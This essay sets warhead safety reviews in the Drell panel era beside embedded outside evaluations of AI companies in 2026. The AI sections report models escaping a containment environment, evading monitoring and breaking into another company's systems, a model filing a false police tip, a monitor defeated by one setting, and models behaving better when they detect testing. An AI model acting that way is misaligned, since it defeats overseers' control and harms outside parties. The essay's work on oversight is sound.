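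He estimated that adding IHE to a type of warhead took six nuclear tests on average, and adding a fire-resistant pit to one that already had IHE took three. Under the existing retirement schedule, 13 types would lack IHE in 1995 and another seven would lack only the pit. Fitting both features throughout the stockpile would therefore take

13 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 99 tests.

If the government retired old weapons sooner, only three types would lack insensitive high explosive (IHE) and six would lack only a fire-resistant pit. The number of tests needed would fall to 36, or 18 if the government settled for IHE alone. Kidder preferred the smallest programme, which he estimated at 10 to 20 tests. To compensate for the lack of fire-resistant pits, he proposed a peacetime ban on flying nuclear weapons or keeping them aboard aircraft that were refuelling, starting their engines or standing near active runways.

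The number of tests mattered because some members of Congress wanted a treaty banning all tests. Von Hippel described how the case against a ban had changed. Until 1978, opponents mainly argued that the Soviet Union could hide small underground explosions, and after that they argued that only testing could keep warheads reliable. During 1990, safety became the weapons laboratories' leading argument. That July, Brent Scowcroft, the President's national security adviser, told members of Congress that the recent revelations about warhead safety underlined the importance of testing.

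The laboratories therefore had an interest in publicising safety problems. That interest is a better reason to be wary of the most ambitious remedies than to doubt that the problems existed. Peurifoy had been pressing for repairs since 1974, and Kidder, whom supporters of a test ban had chosen as their expert, confirmed most of the faults. But new warhead designs would have kept the laboratories testing for years, while better electrical safety and restrictions on aircraft required no nuclear tests. Von Hippel noted that the panel had not discussed what its proposals would mean for arms control.

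### What the departments did about the W88

The clearest physical change attributed to the panel was in how the Navy loaded Trident missiles. Kidder reported in July 1991 that, following a panel recommendation, crews now attached the warheads only after the missile was in its launch tube. This meant that no warheads would surround the motor if it detonated during loading, and it did not reduce the missile's range or payload. The change may have taken time to complete, since John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in May 1993 that officials were still looking into steps of this kind.

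The policy review ended without a redesign. Robert Barker of the Pentagon told the Senate in March 1992 that the Air Force, Navy and Energy Department had helped evaluate every nuclear ballistic missile and had found "not now sufficient evidence" to justify changing either warheads or propellants. In May 1993 Deutch said that IHE in the W88 would not be worth its cost of more than $3 billion, and the admiral in charge of the Navy's missile programme said that it would not make the warhead safer. These statements appear in Greg Mello's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995), a paper for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs, which argued against spending more on safer warheads.

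The panel had wanted supporters of the existing design to show that it was safe, but Barker reversed this burden of proof by asking whether there was enough evidence to justify a change. His conclusion may still have been reasonable, because the new loading procedure dealt with the accident that most worried the panel, and the remaining benefit of insensitive high explosive was probably small for its cost.

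Steve Fetter and von Hippel had tried to quantify that benefit, Mello reports. They supposed that the explosive in ten W88s detonated upwind of Seattle and eventually caused about 1,000 deaths from cancer. If the chance of such an accident was 0.1 percent a year, IHE would prevent one death a year on average. They put the cost of the whole programme at $1 billion, or around $100 million per death avoided, which implies that they counted about ten years of benefit. At Deutch's price of $3 billion, the warheads would have to serve for thirty years to achieve the same cost per death avoided. By comparison, highway improvements could save a life for $300,000 or less. However, Fetter and von Hippel assumed the 0.1 percent for the sake of argument, and they left out clean-up costs and any chance of a nuclear explosion.

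The Air Force rejected fire-resistant pits for existing bombs and cruise missiles that already had ENDS and IHE. It told the Nuclear Weapons Council in August 1991 that fitting the pits would create more risk than they would remove. Drell's position also shifted. Writing with Peurifoy in 1994, he opposed changing the nuclear components of warheads once a test ban made it impossible to test the result. They thought a strong international nonproliferation regime would do more for safety, and that the Navy could shield Trident's motor or change its propellant if the missile needed improvement.

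### The fate of the new safety bodies

The two departments created the advisory committee. The Federal Register's *Renewal of the Joint Advisory Committee on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2000) shows that the committee was still advising both Secretaries a decade after the panel proposed it. The committee had four to seven members and could include serving government employees, although the panel had wanted senior civilians and retired officers. Today's Advisory Committee for Nuclear Security, whose charter dates from January 2025, has a broader remit and advises only the head of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency.

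It is unclear whether the departments ever set up the panel's joint red teams. The U.S. Code now requires the head of each weapons laboratory to use red teams, with experts from the other two laboratories, when assessing the stockpile. This keeps the panel's idea that rival specialists should check one another's work, but the teams belong to the laboratories. The panel wanted the Defense Department to share responsibility so that the military would accept the findings.

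In 1991 Cheney and Watkins signed a joint policy statement on the importance of nuclear weapon safety. Stevens credits it with fulfilling half of one of the panel's recommendations. The other half called for a strategy to correct the faults in existing weapons, but the statement contained no schedule or list of repairs.

The panel had expected the Nuclear Weapons Council's safety committee to continue alongside the new bodies, but over time the agencies sent less senior people to its meetings. In mid-1994 the Council, citing efficiency, merged it with another committee, although it met for only two hours a month. Richard Hahn, one of the safety committee's original members, had objected in writing. Stevens thought the merger left safety reviews without enough independence or technical expertise. He was a committed supporter of the old safety organisation, but the attendance lists show the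 drop in seniority he describes.

### Retirements and the warheads that remained

The largest improvement came from retiring weapons, for which the panel deserves little credit. In September 1990, three months before the panel reported, Kidder wrote that most of the older weapons were due to be retired without replacement. He expected the artillery shells to leave Europe because Germany was reuniting and the Warsaw Pact had collapsed. A year later Bush ordered the elimination of all ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including the shells, and took the bombers off alert. Barker's successor told Congress in 1994 that the stockpile was becoming safer "simply because we are retiring older weapons".

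In a December 1991 update, Kidder calculated that once these retirements were complete, every remaining weapon would have both ENDS and IHE except three missile warheads: the W76 and W88 on Trident and the W78 on the land-based Minuteman III. All three were still in the stockpile almost thirty years later, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook.

The handbook listed a W88 refurbishment scheduled for 2022 and classed it as an alteration, which is a smaller change than a new version of a warhead. Switching to IHE would have required an essentially new design, so the W88 almost certainly still contains conventional explosive. The Defense Department expected to replace the warhead between about 2035 and 2040, more than 50 years after its explosive was chosen in 1983.

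## Comparison with outside reviews of AI systems in use

### Earlier uses of the analogy

People often compare AI with nuclear technology, but these comparisons seldom involve warhead safety. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) listed well-known examples. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

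The academic literature has a similar emphasis. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most deal with early attempts to control the bomb, deterrence, treaties or international agencies. A newer group deals with domestic safety regulation, but draws mainly on civilian nuclear power and industries such as aviation. The review does not mention the Drell panel.

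Peurifoy's campaign has attracted a little more interest. *Case study* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described it as an example of reducing catastrophic risk from inside a bureaucracy, and a few online commentators on AI have mentioned strong and weak links in passing. Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of the panel's review with outside reviews of AI.

Critics of nuclear analogies point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that software is harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks history can still show what to avoid, and she considers it useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. She also cites other scholars' warning that a single history cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

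### Outside review in late 2026

Until recently, outside testers usually questioned an AI model through a remote connection shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped the closed environment meant to contain them, evaded monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that remote testing shortly before release could not have caught this incident. The models were still in development, so a check of the finished product would have come too late.

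The alternative is to give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has to a company's systems, staff and documents, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes. The first such assessment took place in March 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One person from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, which made it much less likely that anyone would check it.

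METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic has since made a longer commitment. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require some redactions.

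METR's first assessment under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose which of them depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

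The arrangement left room for disagreement. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limited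 its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

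Government involvement is mostly voluntary or still under discussion. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by December 31. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months. Illinois has gone further. Charnock and colleagues note that its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the act.

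### Proposals for stronger reviews

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. It sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it equates with the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels.

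Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks of AI that companies use internally. They recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As the system matures, evaluators would also take the worst unresolved cases to a government body.

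Peurifoy had no such route. But a route to the board helps only if the board is willing to overrule the managers who want to keep a system running.

### The arrangements compared

| | Drell panel, 1990 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI's four assessors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions the review | A committee of Congress | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What reviewers may see | Classified briefings and safety studies; visits to two bases | Internal tools and non-public information, with employee-like access | Material within each assessor's agreed scope |
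| Who can redact or delay | Government secrecy rules covered the assessments of individual weapons | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto conclusions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Whom reviewers can alert | Congress, the departments and the public | The company, and the public through published reports | The company, and the public through published reports |
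| Who must act on the findings | Nobody, though Congress could apply pressure | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides |
| Are systems already in use covered? | Yes, the whole stockpile | Yes, including models in use inside the company | Partly; the work centres on training, testing and internal use |

The AI reviewers have better access than the panel did. The panel had about seven months and relied largely on briefings, whereas METR's staff can ask follow-up questions of the people who run the system. Charnock and colleagues think this access also makes it easier to notice when a company has left something out.

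The panel had the stronger political position. Congress appointed it to examine two departments that had not asked for a review and could not end its work, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their reviewers. A company that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a voluntary system exposes only the companies that cooperate. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to join, but it would also let the company suppress the most important findings.

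Officials with the necessary clearances could read the Drell panel's classified findings, but when an AI company redacts a report, perhaps nobody outside the company and the review team can read the full version. Brundage and colleagues propose giving complete reports to boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. That would protect trade secrets without leaving the company as the only judge of the evidence.

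Both fields have few qualified reviewers. The Drell panel wanted Congress to relax restrictions on experts who moved between the laboratories and government, whereas Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. They also want new ways of paying auditors so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine. Stricter rules are probably right for AI, because an evaluator may hope for a job at the company under review, but they will shrink an already small pool of reviewers.

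### The false police tip

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic had released the previous October, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune covered the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic included the incident among several in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) and described the overall impact as minimal.

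An outside tester who only questioned Haiku would probably have missed the danger, which depended on the model's access to a live website. Someone inside the company could have asked why an AI agent could submit forms to real organisations, and whether anyone would notice if it did. METR's pilot in March shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, but the pilot covered only part of the system, and METR's six staff arrived after the incident.

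Reviewers might also have shortened the delay by sampling the records of what agents did online. They could have found the tip within days if the sample had included it. A single form is easy to miss among many harmless actions, so an automatic alert whenever an agent sends something to an outside organisation would be a better remedy.

A retrofit could mean retraining Haiku, or adding software that blocks such actions or holds them for human approval. Anthropic took the quicker step of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like Cheney's order on the SRAM-A, this reduced the exposure but left the underlying fault to be fixed later. The suspension also did not cover customers who connect the same model to the internet.

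Anthropic could go further and withdraw Haiku from service. This would be much faster than collecting warheads from air bases, because the model runs on computers that the company or its partners control. But it would disrupt customers, and other Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites. For an incident this small, restricting what models can do online makes more sense than withdrawing one of them.

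Officials failed to act on years of warnings about the SRAM-A missile, but in this incident there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip and ignored it. Unlike the Drell panel, which mostly had to confirm a problem, outside reviewers of AI will often have to discover one.

### How AI models differ from warheads

The 1968 criteria gave the panel a standard for judging weapons. Cold War nuclear analysis produced accepted risk thresholds, but governments have yet to agree on any for AI, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). The thresholds proposed for AI often measure something other than risk. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The suggested starting points ran from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold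 range. Such a figure can identify the models that deserve scrutiny, but it does not set a limit on the chance of an accident.

AI companies set their own thresholds, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows. The problem is that the same company writes the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. In 1990 the Air Force could dispute how likely an accident was but could not change Walske's limits.

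Warhead designers had known remedies in enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) and insensitive high explosive. AI developers can restrict what a model has access to, but they have no component that reliably prevents bad behaviour in every situation. An outside review may therefore find a serious fault that nobody knows how to repair, and the options would then be to restrict the model or withdraw it.

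Testing is also harder because an AI model, unlike a weapon's circuit board, may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research reports that its earlier joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Reviewers can partly avoid this problem by studying records of ordinary internal use, which is one purpose of Apollo's pilot, but a model that expects monitoring may behave cautiously during ordinary use too.

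Models also change much faster than weapons. The SRAM-A's warhead was in service for about two decades. METR published its review of Anthropic's July 15 models sixteen weeks later, on November 5. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. A review that took as long as the Drell panel's could easily describe a model that most customers had stopped using.

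Fast replacement doesn't necessarily solve the problem of old, unsafe AI systems. A new model is usually more capable than the one it replaces, so it can do more damage if it shares the same fault. In 1974, Sandia's managers used much the same argument for replacement to oppose a retrofit. Their argument is stronger for AI, since the replacements do arrive.

Models whose weights anyone can download are the hardest case for a late review. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and once people have copied them, the developer cannot recall every copy or force users to install a repair. The government, by contrast, could locate and retire every W69. Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A review after release can warn users and improve the next version, but only a review before release can keep a dangerous model out of circulation.

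### The case for the organisational lessons

These differences are mainly reasons not to copy the technical side of warhead safety. The panel's main remedies were organisational. Red teams and direct access to the two Secretaries, for example, do not depend on the physics of plutonium or on a model staying in service for twenty years. The monitoring flaw that METR found in March could have affected successive models until Anthropic fixed it.

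The panel's rule on the burden of proof is harder to transfer to AI. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar dispute there. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need convincing evidence of danger before they step in, and wants tests designed to provide it. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety" instead. Their position is closer to the panel's, but the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Applying the rule strictly would therefore stop the release of almost every advanced model.

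A workable version would require evidence about particular uses. For example, before letting a model act on live websites, a company could have to show that its monitoring catches unauthorised actions and that staff can stop them quickly. Outside reviewers could test both claims. Under the present voluntary arrangements, the company would still decide how many missed actions are too many.
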